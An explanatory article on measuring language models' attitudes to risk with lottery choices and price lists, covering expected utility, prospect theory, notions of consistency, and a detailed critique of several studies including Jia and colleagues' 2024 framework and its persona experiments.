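# How researchers measure the choices of language models under uncertainty

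## Choices between gambles and what they reveal

People increasingly use language models for decisions with uncertain outcomes. The University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026) reports that some of these decisions are in military settings. Researchers have therefore begun to study whether the models have anything like an attitude to risk. The usual method comes from experimental economics. Researchers offer the model a gamble and a safer alternative, record its choice, and repeat with different amounts. From enough choices, they can estimate a few numbers that describe the model's preferences, such as how much it gives up for safety or how much more heavily losses count than gains in its choices.

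### One question, many answers

A model writes its answer one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 70% and "B" 30%. At temperature 1 the draw follows those probabilities, so about three answers in ten will be "B". At temperature 0.5 "A" comes up about 84% of the time, and near zero it comes up almost every time. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the randomness affects the reasoning too, and one unlikely word near the start can change the rest of the calculation.

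A single answer is therefore weak evidence, so researchers repeat the question. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with human subjects in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asking each question ten times at temperature 1 and recording how often the model picked each option. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked 50 times in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked 300 times in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* and treated every query as if it went to a different person. This lets them reuse the statistics of human experiments, but 300 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 300 people, and their spread depends partly on the temperature the experimenter sets. Helzner (2026) deliberately varied the temperature in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*.

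Most tests of language models score the share of answers that match an answer key. A choice between a sure 8 tokens (points in a game) and a 50% chance of 20 has no right answer to put in a key, because a careful person might take either. Helzner separates two ways of judging a decision maker. One compares the choices with an answer key, and the other checks whether they fit together in the way some stated standard requires. He could not build a credible key for one of his own test cases, the sorting of insurance claims, because experts' judgments vary and the key would depend on which experts he asked. Scoring choices by their results is worse, because winning the 20 tokens is a matter of luck and poor evidence that taking the gamble was sensible. Researchers are left with the pattern in the choices, and they need some vocabulary to describe it.

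### The price of a gamble

A lottery, also called a gamble or prospect, is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. Its expected value is its average payoff, calculated by multiplying each amount by its probability and adding the results. A lottery that pays 20 tokens with 50% probability and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens.

The chooser then compares that gamble with various sure amounts. The sure amount that the chooser finds as good as the gamble is the gamble's certainty equivalent. If it is 8 tokens, the chooser is giving up 2 tokens of average payoff to avoid the risk. The risk premium is the certainty equivalent minus the expected value, as a share of the expected value: (8 − 10) / 10 = −20%. A negative premium means risk aversion, zero means risk neutrality and a positive one means risk seeking. (Textbooks often subtract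 in the opposite order, which makes the premium positive for risk aversion.) Mikaelson and colleagues use this same gamble, with sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, but they divide the difference by the gamble's spread, so their premiums are on a different scale.

People do not always choose the option with the higher expected value. The oldest demonstration is the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at 2 and doubles with every tail. The first toss contributes ½ × 2 = 1 to the expected value, the second ¼ × 4 = 1, and so on without end, so the expected value is infinite. Yet people will pay only a limited sum to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) studies language models using this game, which is useful in practice because the player must name a price.

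Daniel Bernoulli's answer, in 1738, was that an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. Expected utility theory turns this into a rule. Replace each payoff x by its utility u(x), the worth of x to the chooser, and average those instead:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

A common choice for u is a power function, u(x) = x^a, where a is the payoff exponent. With a = 1, the rule is the same as expected value. With a = 0.5, the square root, the 20-token gamble has a utility of 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.24, the same as a sure 5 tokens (√5 ≈ 2.24). A certainty equivalent of 8 tokens corresponds to an exponent of about 0.76. An exponent above 1 produces risk-seeking choices.

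The exponent here reflects both how someone feels about risk and how much they value extra money. As Mikaelson and colleagues point out, someone who turns down a long shot at a fortune may dislike risk or may just have no use for that much money, and economic models often represent both with one parameter.

### Prospect theory

Expected utility theory allows the value of a payoff to be nonlinear in its size, but it treats an extra percentage point of probability of winning as worth the same whatever the starting probability. Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that going from 99% to 100% influences people's choices more than going from 10% to 11%. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) criticised expected utility as a description of human choice and offered a replacement. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised that theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory* and fitted its formulas to the choices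 of 25 graduate students. Most work on language models uses those formulas or similar ones.

The theory first measures payoffs as gains and losses from a reference point, usually zero, and gives them a value:

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^a for losses.

The students' median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses. The multiplier λ (lambda) measures loss aversion, which is how many times more a loss counts than a gain of the same size, and its median was 2.25. The raw answers also show loss aversion. The median student considered a bet with a 50% chance of losing $100 as good as no bet only if it also offered a 50% chance of winning $202.

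Then a probability weighting function replaces each stated probability p by the weight the chooser acts on:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, probabilities are not distorted. The students' median γ for gains was 0.61, and at that value a 5% chance counts as about 13%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 90% chance as 71%. Some papers use Drazen Prelec's formula instead, in which a parameter of 1 also means no distortion and values below 1 also inflate small chances.

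For the 20-token gamble, the exponent of 0.88 alone gives a certainty equivalent of 9.1 tokens, which is mildly cautious. Treating the 50% chance as 42% lowers it to 7.5, a risk premium of about −25%. Most of the caution therefore comes from the distorted probability. But a chooser with undistorted probabilities and an exponent of 0.70 would also have a certainty equivalent of about 7.5, so repeating this one gamble cannot distinguish the two. To do that, an experimenter also has to vary the probabilities.

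Varying the probabilities also reveals behaviour that a test using only even odds would miss and a single label like "risk averse" would hide. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment priced a 50% chance of $100 at $36, which is 28% below its expected value, and a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value. The pattern reverses for losses, where people gamble to escape a likely loss and pay to be rid of an unlikely one.

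Two large surveys of human experiments give better reference points than a study of 25 students. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average payoff exponent of 0.67 for gains and an average sensitivity to probabilities of 0.68, where 1 is perfect sensitivity. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) found a mean loss aversion coefficient of 1.955 across 607 estimates.

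None of these figures is a target that a model should match. Expected utility is a widely shared standard for how one ought to choose, while prospect theory describes how people do choose, and Helzner warns against confusing the two. A model whose choices closely fit prospect theory resembles people in that respect, but the fit doesn't show whether it decides well.

#### A warning about sigma

Papers in this field usually report the curvature of the value function as σ (sigma), but they define it in two opposite ways. In *Risk and Time Preferences* (Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen, 2010), σ is the payoff exponent, so σ = 1 means risk neutrality and a low σ means strong risk aversion. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition, and Ge and colleagues also put risk neutrality at σ = 1. Jia and colleagues write the exponent as 1 − σ, so σ = 0 means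 risk neutrality and a high σ means strong risk aversion.

With a reported σ of 0.3 and undistorted probabilities, the 20-token gamble is worth about 2 tokens to the chooser under the first convention and about 7.4 under the second. Anyone who compares the two kinds of table without converting the values will get the comparison backwards. All values here are therefore payoff exponents, converted where necessary. An exponent of 1 means risk neutrality, and an exponent below 1 means risk aversion over gains.

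### Price lists

Asking people directly for their certainty equivalent works badly, partly because they name one price when selling a gamble and another when buying it. A price list instead gives them a table of paired options in which one option improves row by row, and the row where the chooser switches to that option reveals the preference. The format dates from around the 1960s, but *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) contains the version usually cited.

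Their list has ten rows. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of getting the better payoff, which is the same for both options, is 10% in the first row, 20% in the second, and so on up to 100%. In the first row, A's expected value is $1.17 higher, so only an extreme risk seeker would take B. From the fifth row on, B has the higher expected value. A risk-neutral person therefore picks A four times and then B six times, and a more cautious person keeps choosing A for more rows. The last row checks comprehension. It is the only row with a right answer, because B pays $3.85 for certain and A pays $2.00 for certain.

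Each switching row corresponds to a range of exponents. Holt and Laury write the exponent as 1 − r, so the table converts their ranges for r into ranges for the exponent. It also gives the share of people in each range.

| Safe choices out of ten | Payoff exponent | Low stakes, paid | Stakes × 20, hypothetical | Stakes × 20, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | above 1.49 | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.15 to 1.49 | 6% | 8% | 4% |
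| 4 (risk neutral) | 0.85 to 1.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.59 to 0.85 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.32 to 0.59 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.03 to 0.32 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8–10 | below 0.03 | 4% | 6% | 17% |

About two thirds of people were risk averse even over a few dollars. Multiplying the stakes by 20 changed little when the payoffs were hypothetical, but when the experimenters paid the larger sums in cash, the risk-averse share rose to about four fifths. If each person had one fixed exponent, multiplying every payoff by 20 would not change anyone's choices, so the cash result is also evidence against a single number per person. Tversky and Kahneman had not tied their students' pay to results because, in their experience, it made little difference. That may be fine for small sums, but it looks doubtful for large ones. Language models mostly play for hypothetical money, so the hypothetical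 results are probably the fairer comparison.

Prospect theory has three parameters to estimate, but one list yields only one number. Tanaka and colleagues, working in Vietnamese villages, therefore designed three lists with 35 rows in all. The row where a person switches in the first list is compatible with a band of paired values for the exponent and the weighting parameter. The switch in the second list gives another band that runs the other way, and the two parameters are estimated approximately from where the bands cross. The third list includes losses and is used to estimate λ, the loss aversion parameter. The villagers' average exponents were 0.59 in the south and 0.63 in the north, and their average loss aversion was 2.63. Researchers later gave lists of this design to language models.

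Such numbers seem to depend a good deal on the questionnaire. Imai and colleagues found that the method of elicitation was the best predictor of the parameters that a human study reports. Studies with choice lists, for example, find a less curved value function than studies that present one pair at a time. They don't claim that the method causes the difference, since studies that differ in method also differ in other ways. Still, when researchers measure a model one way and humans another, a gap between the two could come from the questionnaires.

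### Four things called consistency

Choices between gambles have no answer key, so much of the evaluation depends on whether a model's choices are consistent. Researchers use "consistent" for at least four properties, which the 20-token gamble can illustrate.

A model's choice is repeatable if the model gives the same answer when given the same prompt again. Taking a guaranteed 8 tokens over a gamble in 49 out of 50 runs counts as repeatable, but doing so in only 27 does not.

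Invariance means that the answer stays the same when the same decision problem is presented differently. Listing the gamble first, or writing "5 in 10 times" instead of "50%", should not change the answer.

A set of choices is coherent if they all fit a single ranking of the options. Suppose a model prefers a sure 8 tokens to the gamble, and the gamble to a sure 9. It surely also prefers 9 tokens to 8, so its preferences run in a circle. Economists formally test for such circles in spending decisions with the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Other researchers tolerate some lapses by fitting a softmax rule, a formula under which better-scored options are chosen more often but not always.

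Carry-over means that a model shows the same attitude to risk in one task as in another. If it gives up 20% of expected value to avoid risk with tokens, does it also do so with thousands of dollars, on behalf of somebody else, or in choices about medical treatment?

A model can give repeatable answers that still depend on the order of the options. One that always picks the first option is perfectly repeatable, but its choice changes whenever the options trade places. In a price list, it would also appear extremely cautious if the sure amount came first and extremely risk-seeking if the gamble did. Ge and colleagues score repeatability as the average share of the more frequent answer, and invariance to order as 1 minus the average shift in choice when the options trade places. The first-option model scores 1 for repeatability and 0 for invariance. A model that answers by coin flip scores 0.5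 and 1, because on average it is equally random in either order. The conversational models in their study repeated their own answers more reliably than people in the human pool agreed with one another, but the order of the options strongly affected the models' choices.

A model can fail the carry-over test while passing the other three, and that need not be a fault. A model that maximises expected value with game tokens but is cautious with somebody's pension may be doing what its user wants. Conversely, a program that always picks the option with the higher expected value would pass all four tests, so a model can score high for consistency without having any particular attitude to risk.

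People are a modest benchmark for consistency in choices between gambles. When Tversky and Kahneman gave the same students the same gambles in different sessions, the two sets of certainty equivalents correlated at only 0.55. Some correlations across different kinds of gamble were close to zero, and they concluded that "there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking". Coherence is harder to judge because the classic experiments partly prevented or overlooked contradictions. In Holt and Laury's first list, 28 of 212 people switched to the risky option and then back again, but the analysis counted only how many safe choices they made. Tanaka and colleagues asked each villager to name the row at which to switch, so nobody could switch twice. Tversky and Kahneman's computer rejected contradictory answers and showed the problem again. These are reasonable ways to estimate parameters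 for people who make slips, but they can produce a plausible exponent for a language model even when its choices contradict each other.

The labels differ from paper to paper. Ge and colleagues call repeatability "decisiveness" and use "consistency" for invariance to order, framing and the kind of explanation the prompt requests. Mikaelson and colleagues use "stability" for both repeatability and invariance, and keep "consistency" for carry-over. Helzner calls coherence "internal consistency". In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) describe the risk preferences of 50 models as "stable". They also report that alignment training (training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest) induces caution that persists against prompts, which is closer to invariance, and affects economic forecasts, which is closer to carry-over. A reader who sees "consistent" or "stable" in an abstract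 should check what the researchers varied.

### What is uncertain

"Uncertainty" can also mean two things. In every example so far, the chooser knows the odds but not the outcome, which economists call risk. When the odds are unknown too, they call it ambiguity. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with an unknown mix. A price list with stated probabilities cannot measure this reluctance to bet on unknown odds.

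A prompt can also leave the user's goals or circumstances open. Someone who asks a model to choose between a fixed and a variable mortgage without mentioning savings or income has left out the most important information, which even perfect knowledge of future interest rates would not supply. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán discuss how to fit an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, to that user's own attitude to risk, and what data about the user this would require. Jia and colleagues have "uncertain context" in their title, but their lotteries state every probability. They vary the description of a person in the prompt, which can include age, sex or disability, and their "context-free" condition contains only the lottery instructions.

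## The 2024 framework: three lists of lotteries

In 2024, Jia and colleagues adapted the Vietnamese price lists for language models and gave them to GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, three leading commercial models of the time. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the estimates are mainly of historical interest. The method is still worth studying because small details of the questionnaire explain a good part of the results, and anyone who gives a price list to a model has to make the same choices about those details.

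The project began with a complaint about earlier work. Some researchers had applied prospect theory's value function to models without first checking that the models chose that way, which Jia and colleagues called circular reasoning. They wanted a formula that includes expected utility theory as a special case. Theirs combines the usual value function, with its payoff exponent and loss aversion λ, with Prelec's weighting function:

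w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

At α = 0.69, a 10% chance counts as about 17% and a 70% chance as about 61%. If α and λ both equal 1, the formula reduces to expected utility.

### From three answers to three parameters

The questionnaire keeps the three lists and 35 rows of the Vietnamese original. Option B improves relative to option A as you move down each list.

| List | Option A | Option B | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
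| 1 | 30% chance of 20, otherwise 5 | 10% chance of a prize, otherwise 2; the prize rises from 34 to 850 | 14 |
| 2 | 90% chance of 20, otherwise 15 | 70% chance of a prize, otherwise 2; the prize rises from 27 to 65 | 14 |
| 3 | Even odds of a gain and a small loss | Even odds of a larger gain and a larger loss | 7 |

For each list, the model gives the number of the last row in which it takes option A, instead of choosing in every row. The researchers assume that it takes option B in all later rows.

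A program that always picks the option with the higher expected value would answer 7 in list 1, 1 in list 2 and 1 in list 3. In list 1, option A is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 in every row, while option B is worth 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.3 in row 7 and 11 in row 8. In list 2, A is worth 19.5, and B is worth the same in row 1 (0.7 × 27 + 0.3 × 2 = 19.5) and 20.2 in row 2. In list 3, A is worth 5 in row 1, against 2.5 for B, but A's expected value falls to 0 in row 2.

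Each answer gives two inequalities. For example, an answer of 7 in list 1 means that A has the higher value in row 7 and B does in row 8. The answers to lists 1 and 2 therefore give four inequalities, all involving the payoff exponent and α. Jia and colleagues start with wide intervals for the two parameters, narrow them until only values that satisfy all four inequalities remain, and report the midpoints. For the program, the exponent can lie between about 0.88 and 1.01, and α between about 0.93 and 1.05. The midpoints are 0.94 and 0.99, close to the true value of 1 for both parameters.

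Caution makes a chooser stay with option A for longer in both lists, but distorting probabilities moves the switch to option B in opposite directions. Someone who overweights small chances and underweights large ones switches early in list 1, where B's prize has a 10% chance, and late in list 2, where it has a 70% chance. In Tanaka and colleagues' conversion table, at a payoff exponent of 0.7, raising α from 0.4 to 1 moves the first row where the chooser picks B from 4 to 10 in list 1, and from 10 to 4 in list 2.

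List 3 then gives λ. Its odds are always even, so the probability weights cancel. In row 2, option A wins or loses 2, while B wins 15 or loses 10. With a payoff exponent of 1, choosing A implies 2 − 2λ > 15 − 10λ, or λ > 1.625. In row 3, A wins only 0.5, so choosing B implies 0.5 − 2λ < 15 − 10λ, or λ < 1.8125. An answer of 2 therefore puts λ between 1.625 and 1.8125. The table gives the same calculation for every permitted answer, with an exponent of 1 and with the more typical 0.7.

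| Answer | A in that row | B in that row | λ at exponent 1 | Midpoint | λ at exponent 0.7 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 or −2 | +15 or −10 | 0.38 to 1.63 | 1.00 | 0.28 to 1.49 | 0.88 |
| 2 | +2 or −2 | +15 or −10 | 1.63 to 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.49 to 1.78 | 1.63 |
| 3 | +0.5 or −2 | +15 or −10 | 1.81 to 2.42 | 2.11 | 1.78 to 2.27 | 2.03 |
| 4 | +0.5 or −2 | +15 or −8 | 2.42 to 3.63 | 3.02 | 2.27 to 3.67 | 2.97 |
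| 5 | +0.5 or −4 | +15 or −8 | 3.63 to 4.83 | 4.23 | 3.67 to 4.77 | 4.22 |
| 6 | +0.5 or −4 | +15 or −7 | 4.83 to 14.50 | 9.67 | 4.77 to 13.54 | 9.16 |

The payoff exponent hardly affects λ, which is a strength of the design. But the intervals for λ are very uneven. An answer of 2 gives λ to within a few tenths, while an answer of 6 leaves a range of nearly nine units.

### What the models answered

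In the main experiment, the models saw only the lottery instructions. Across 300 runs per model, all three were risk averse, and every run produced a payoff exponent below 1. GPT-4-Turbo was the most cautious about gains and the least loss averse. Its α was above 1, so it underweighted small chances, the opposite of the usual human pattern. Claude 3 Opus was the least cautious about gains and by far the most loss averse, and it overweighted small chances. Gemini 1.0 Pro came between the other two.

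Jia and colleagues compare these results with a "human sample". Its means and standard deviations are identical to those that Liu (2013), in *Time to Change What to Sow*, reported for cotton farmers in four Chinese provinces. The table sets both the farmers and the Vietnamese villagers beside the models. The last three rows are for the models when they play a particular person, a man aged 25 to 55 with a middling education who has never married and lives in a city. (They come from the personas experiment below.)

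| Chooser | Payoff exponent | α | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese villagers (Tanaka and colleagues) | 0.59 south, 0.63 north | 0.74 | 2.63 |
| Chinese cotton farmers (Liu) | 0.52 (SD 0.33) | 0.69 (SD 0.23) | 3.47 (SD 3.92) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, no persona | lowest of the three models | above 1 | lowest of the three models |
| Claude 3 Opus, no persona | highest of the three models | 0.555 to 0.810 | mean 6.3, range 2.97 to 9.16 |
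| Gemini 1.0 Pro, no persona | in between | below 1 | in between |
| GPT-4-Turbo as the urban man | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus as the urban man | 0.62 | 0.69 | 2.45 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as the urban man | 0.24 | 1.24 | 2.78 |

The farmers are not typical of people in general. They were about 50 years old on average and had seven years of schooling. Liu studied them to learn why some took years to adopt a better cotton seed. She notes that their loss aversion (λ) is well above the usual figure of about 2 in richer countries. The average in Brown and colleagues' survey of human studies is also close to 2. A model with a λ of 2.7 is less loss averse than the farmers but more loss averse than the survey average, so whether it is more cautious than humans depends on the comparison group.

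Comparing averages also hides how much Liu's farmers varied. Some had payoff exponents well above 1, which makes them risk seekers, and the standard deviation of λ was larger than its mean. None of the models produced a risk-seeking run. If each run stands for one person, as the framework assumes, the simulated population lacks the risk seekers found in the real village.

Jia and colleagues report a standard deviation for Claude's α that cannot be right. They give it as 0.2557, with values ranging from 0.555 to 0.810. A standard deviation can be at most about half the distance between the lowest and highest values, or about 0.13 here. The reported figure nearly equals the full distance, 0.255, so perhaps somebody entered the wrong statistic. The mistake doesn't affect the average, but the spread of the runs is the framework's only evidence on repeatability, and it is unusable for this parameter.

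Jia and colleagues describe the models as broadly similar to humans, with risk aversion, loss aversion and a tendency to overweight small probabilities, but GPT-4-Turbo does not overweight small probabilities. They also suggest that its α above 1 could make it avoid rare scenarios when it writes, and give safer but less creative answers. They did not test this, and choices between sums such as 34 and 20 dollars are weak evidence of how a model writes a short story.

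### Answers that the prompt rules out

The wording of the prompt limits the choices a model can express. For lists 1 and 2, Jia and colleagues ask for only a whole number from 1 to 13, without an explanation. For list 3, they ask for a number from 1 to 6. A model that follows these instructions cannot switch back and forth between options A and B, so it cannot contradict itself within a list. It also cannot choose the same option in every row.

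The framework cannot score coherence, because three answers determine three parameters and leave no data to check the fit. Jia and colleagues set out the generalized axiom of revealed preference in their theory section, but their data contain no choices that could violate it. Tanaka and colleagues chose the payoffs so that any combination of answers would correspond to some set of parameter values. There are 13 × 13 × 6 = 1,014 permitted combinations, and a model that did not understand the lotteries at all would still get an exponent, an α and a λ. The charge of circular reasoning therefore applies to this framework too, at least in part. The framework leaves the parameters free but assumes that a formula of this kind describes the model, an assumption that later researchers tested.

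The Vietnamese villagers also had to name a single switching row. Liu kept that rule in China because, if farmers could switch several times and her results differed a lot from the Vietnamese ones, she could not tell whether the farmers had other preferences or had misunderstood the game. But neither study forced people to switch. The Vietnamese instructions included examples of someone who always chooses A and someone who always chooses B, so that nobody would feel obliged to pick a row in the middle. In China, 7.6% of the farmers chose only A or only B in all three lists, and Liu checked that her main results held without them, in case they had not understood the game. The models cannot answer this way, so their answers cannot show this sign of possible misunderstanding.

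The human games were also played for real money. After all 35 choices, the experimenters drew one row at random and played it. The Chinese farmers won 30 yuan on average, roughly a day's wage, and could have won 850. To make losses possible without taking money from poor people, Liu gave each farmer 10 yuan beforehand. She worried that some would see it as a windfall and mind losing it less. Jia and colleagues tell the model that it starts with 10 dollars, but losing them has no consequences for the model.

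#### Middle answers look human

Average human answers fall near the middle of the lists, which causes trouble when the lists are given to models. Tanaka and colleagues presumably wanted this, since a list works best when few people end up at its edges. But a model that gives the middle answer of 7 to both list 1 and list 2 gets a payoff exponent of about 0.6 and an α of about 0.7, almost exactly the averages of the Vietnamese villagers. If it then answers 3 or 4 in list 3, its λ is between 2 and 3.

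Random answers can also produce human-like values. Based on the pattern in Tanaka and colleagues' conversion table, a model that picks any number from 1 to 13 with equal probability averages about 0.6 for the exponent and 0.7 for α. Picking at random from 1 to 6 in list 3 gives an average λ of about 3.5, close to the Chinese farmers' average of 3.47.

The calculation shows that average results similar to people's are weak evidence in this test that a model chooses as people do. It does not show that the three models were guessing. Claude's values for α all lie between 0.555 and 0.810, while random answers would have scattered them much more widely, and GPT-4-Turbo's α was above 1 on average. The similarity would be stronger evidence if the researchers had also shuffled the rows, swapped the labels of the options or added a few rows with an obviously better option, as Holt and Laury did with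 the last row of their list.

The order of the options causes a similar ambiguity. Jia and colleagues always put the more cautious choice on the left, as Option A, so a model that tends to pick the first option will appear both risk averse and loss averse. A model that prefers small numbers will appear bold.

### Claude's loss aversion

Claude's average λ of 6.3 is the most striking number in the study. Most of it comes from one wide interval.

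The highest answer that the prompt permits in list 3 is 6. At a payoff exponent of 0.7, that answer is consistent with any λ between about 4.8 and 13.5, and the midpoint is 9.16. Claude's reported maximum is 9.1605, which is the midpoint for an answer of 6 at an exponent of 0.495. No lower answer gives more than about 4.4 at these exponents. Claude's average is 6.3, so at least two fifths of its runs must have given the top answer. If λ in those runs was at the bottom of the interval, the average falls to between 4 and 4.6, which is only slightly above the farmers' average.

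The error could also go the other way. A model that would have chosen option A in all seven rows has no option for reporting this, so it also has to answer 6. The interval for that answer then has no upper limit, and 13.5 comes only from how the researchers interpreted the answer.

Rounding made the interval wider. The Chinese version has several payoffs that end in half a yuan, and Jia and colleagues rounded these down to whole numbers. In the last row of list 3, the possible loss in option B is 5.5 yuan in China but 5 dollars for the models. The possible loss in option A is 4 in both versions, so the difference between the losses shrinks from 1.5 to 1, and the upper limit for λ at an exponent of 1 rises from 9.67 to 14.5. At an exponent of 0.7, the same answer gives a λ of 7.0 with the Chinese payoffs and 9.2 with the rounded ones, so Claude's results can't be compared directly with the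 farmers'.

The rounding also changes lists 1 and 2 slightly. With the Chinese payoffs, a program that maximises expected value takes A through row 6 of list 1 instead of row 7. In list 2 it takes B in every row, an answer the prompt does not allow. The permitted answer of 1 is also correct for such a program, but only because the lower payoff of 2 in option B makes the first row an exact tie.

It would have been safer to report the answers themselves, such as "Claude chose row 6 in about half of its runs". The claim that "Claude weighs losses six times as heavily as gains" is more impressive, but it depends on the midpoint of an interval whose upper end is nearly arbitrary.

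### Personas

In further experiments, Jia and colleagues placed a description of a person before each list. The basic version gave the person's age, sex, level of education, marital status, and whether they lived in a rural or urban area. A longer version added sexual orientation, disability, race, religion, and political affiliation. Each description ended with an instruction to consider the risk preferences and decision-making of somebody with those characteristics.

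Simply describing a person to the models had a large effect. Claude's λ was 6.3 without a description and 2.45 for the urban man in the table above. GPT-4-Turbo became much less cautious about gains, and its α dropped below 1. Gemini instead became more cautious and more loss averse, and its α rose above 1. It made no significant difference whether the researchers drew the characteristics at random or matched them to real populations.

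These shifts are difficult to interpret because the persona instruction changes the task. With a persona, the model predicts what somebody else would do instead of choosing for itself, insofar as it has a self. A control prompt describing "a person" with no characteristics would have helped separate the effect of predicting from the effect of being told who the person is.

Jia and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much each parameter changes with one characteristic when the others are held constant. These are some of the larger or more prominent effects, with signs reversed where necessary so that they refer to the payoff exponent.

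| Model | Persona | Parameter | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | older than 55 | α | −0.050 | 0.011 |
| Claude 3 Opus | less than high school | exponent | +0.043 | 0.009 |
| Claude 3 Opus | asexual | exponent | −0.057 | 0.014 |
| Claude 3 Opus | bisexual | exponent | −0.049 | 0.015 |
| Claude 3 Opus | homosexual | exponent | −0.044 | 0.015 |
| Claude 3 Opus | physically disabled | exponent | −0.020 | 0.010 |
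| Claude 3 Opus | younger than 25 | λ | −0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | female | exponent | +0.037 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | younger than 25 | λ | +0.52 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Christian | λ | −0.74 | 0.28 |

Most of these effects are small. If we ignore probability distortion, changing the urban man into a woman raises GPT-4-Turbo's certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of 20 tokens from 7.6 to 8.0 tokens. For the same gamble, changing a heterosexual persona into an asexual one lowers Claude's certainty equivalent from about 7.0 to 6.3 tokens, a difference that could matter if it carried over to financial advice. By contrast, adding any persona cut Claude's λ by more than half.

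The statistics for the longer descriptions are also weaker than they look. Of the 117 coefficients (13 characteristics for three models and three parameters), 19 are starred as statistically significant. According to the note under the table, one star means p < 0.05, which requires a coefficient to be at least about twice its standard error. But the effect of physical disability on GPT-4-Turbo's α, which has one star, is −0.035 with a standard error of 0.020, a ratio of 1.75. Most of the other one-star coefficients also fall short. The stars fit the looser convention that many economists use, in which one star means p < 0.10, so the note appears to be wrong.

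Only 8 of the 117 coefficients are significant at the 5% level based on the printed standard errors, two of them barely. Chance alone would produce about six if none of the characteristics had any effect. The table for the basic descriptions is more convincing because 12 of its 81 coefficients are significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and its significance stars match the stated levels.

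A stricter standard divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Only three effects in the two tables meet it, all for Claude: the lower α for people over 55, the higher exponent for people with little education, and the lower exponent for asexual people. The exponent is also lower for bisexual and homosexual personas, so Claude may well treat sexual minorities as more cautious. But all three estimates for sexual minorities use heterosexual personas as the comparison group, so unusual answers for that group would have shifted all three together.

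Something similar may have happened with politics. Jia and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo is less loss averse when it plays a supporter of Barack Obama, a supporter of Donald Trump or a lifelong Republican than when it plays a lifelong Democrat. The estimates are −0.104, −0.115 and −0.106, and none is significant at the 5% level. The model is unlikely to have a stereotype that applies equally to Obama's supporters and Trump's, so the simplest explanation is that λ came out slightly high for the lifelong Democrats.

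The instruction tells the model to take the person's characteristics into account, so a changed answer is not necessarily bias. It is a stereotype if the real group doesn't differ in that way. Jia and colleagues mention this problem and note that studies of people may find no difference in risk preferences for sexual minorities. They could not say which of the models' adjustments were wrong because they had no answers to the same lotteries from people with the same characteristics.

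### Simulated and real respondents in four cities

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used respondents' answers to lottery questions from four existing transport surveys, with 64 respondents in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to answer the lottery questions as that person. They asked each question three times and kept the majority answer.

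The surveys used different lotteries. In Sydney, people chose nine times between a sure amount and a gamble that paid 20 or 0.5. The Hong Kong survey used the same nine questions with every amount multiplied by 100. In Nanjing, people answered Holt and Laury's ten-row list with its original payoffs. The Dhaka survey, whose respondents were all male taxi drivers, used a list of the same kind with different amounts.

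Song and colleagues fitted a single parameter, the curvature of the utility function. The table converts their estimates into payoff exponents.

| City | Real respondents | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.58 | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| Hong Kong | 0.24 | −0.62 | 0.49 |
| Dhaka | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Nanjing | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

More money still gives more utility when the exponent is negative. Although x^(−0.39) falls as x rises, the study's utility function also divides by the exponent, which reverses the direction. A negative exponent means extreme caution. For example, the Sydney gamble that pays 20 or 0.5 with even odds has an expected value of 10.25. With these exponents, it is worth about 7.3 to the real respondents, 5.6 to o1-mini and 1.7 to GPT-4o.

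GPT-4o was more risk averse than the human respondents in all four cities. o1-mini was more risk averse than the respondents in three cities and less risk averse in Hong Kong. On average, the gap between o1-mini's exponents and the human ones was less than half the gap for GPT-4o.

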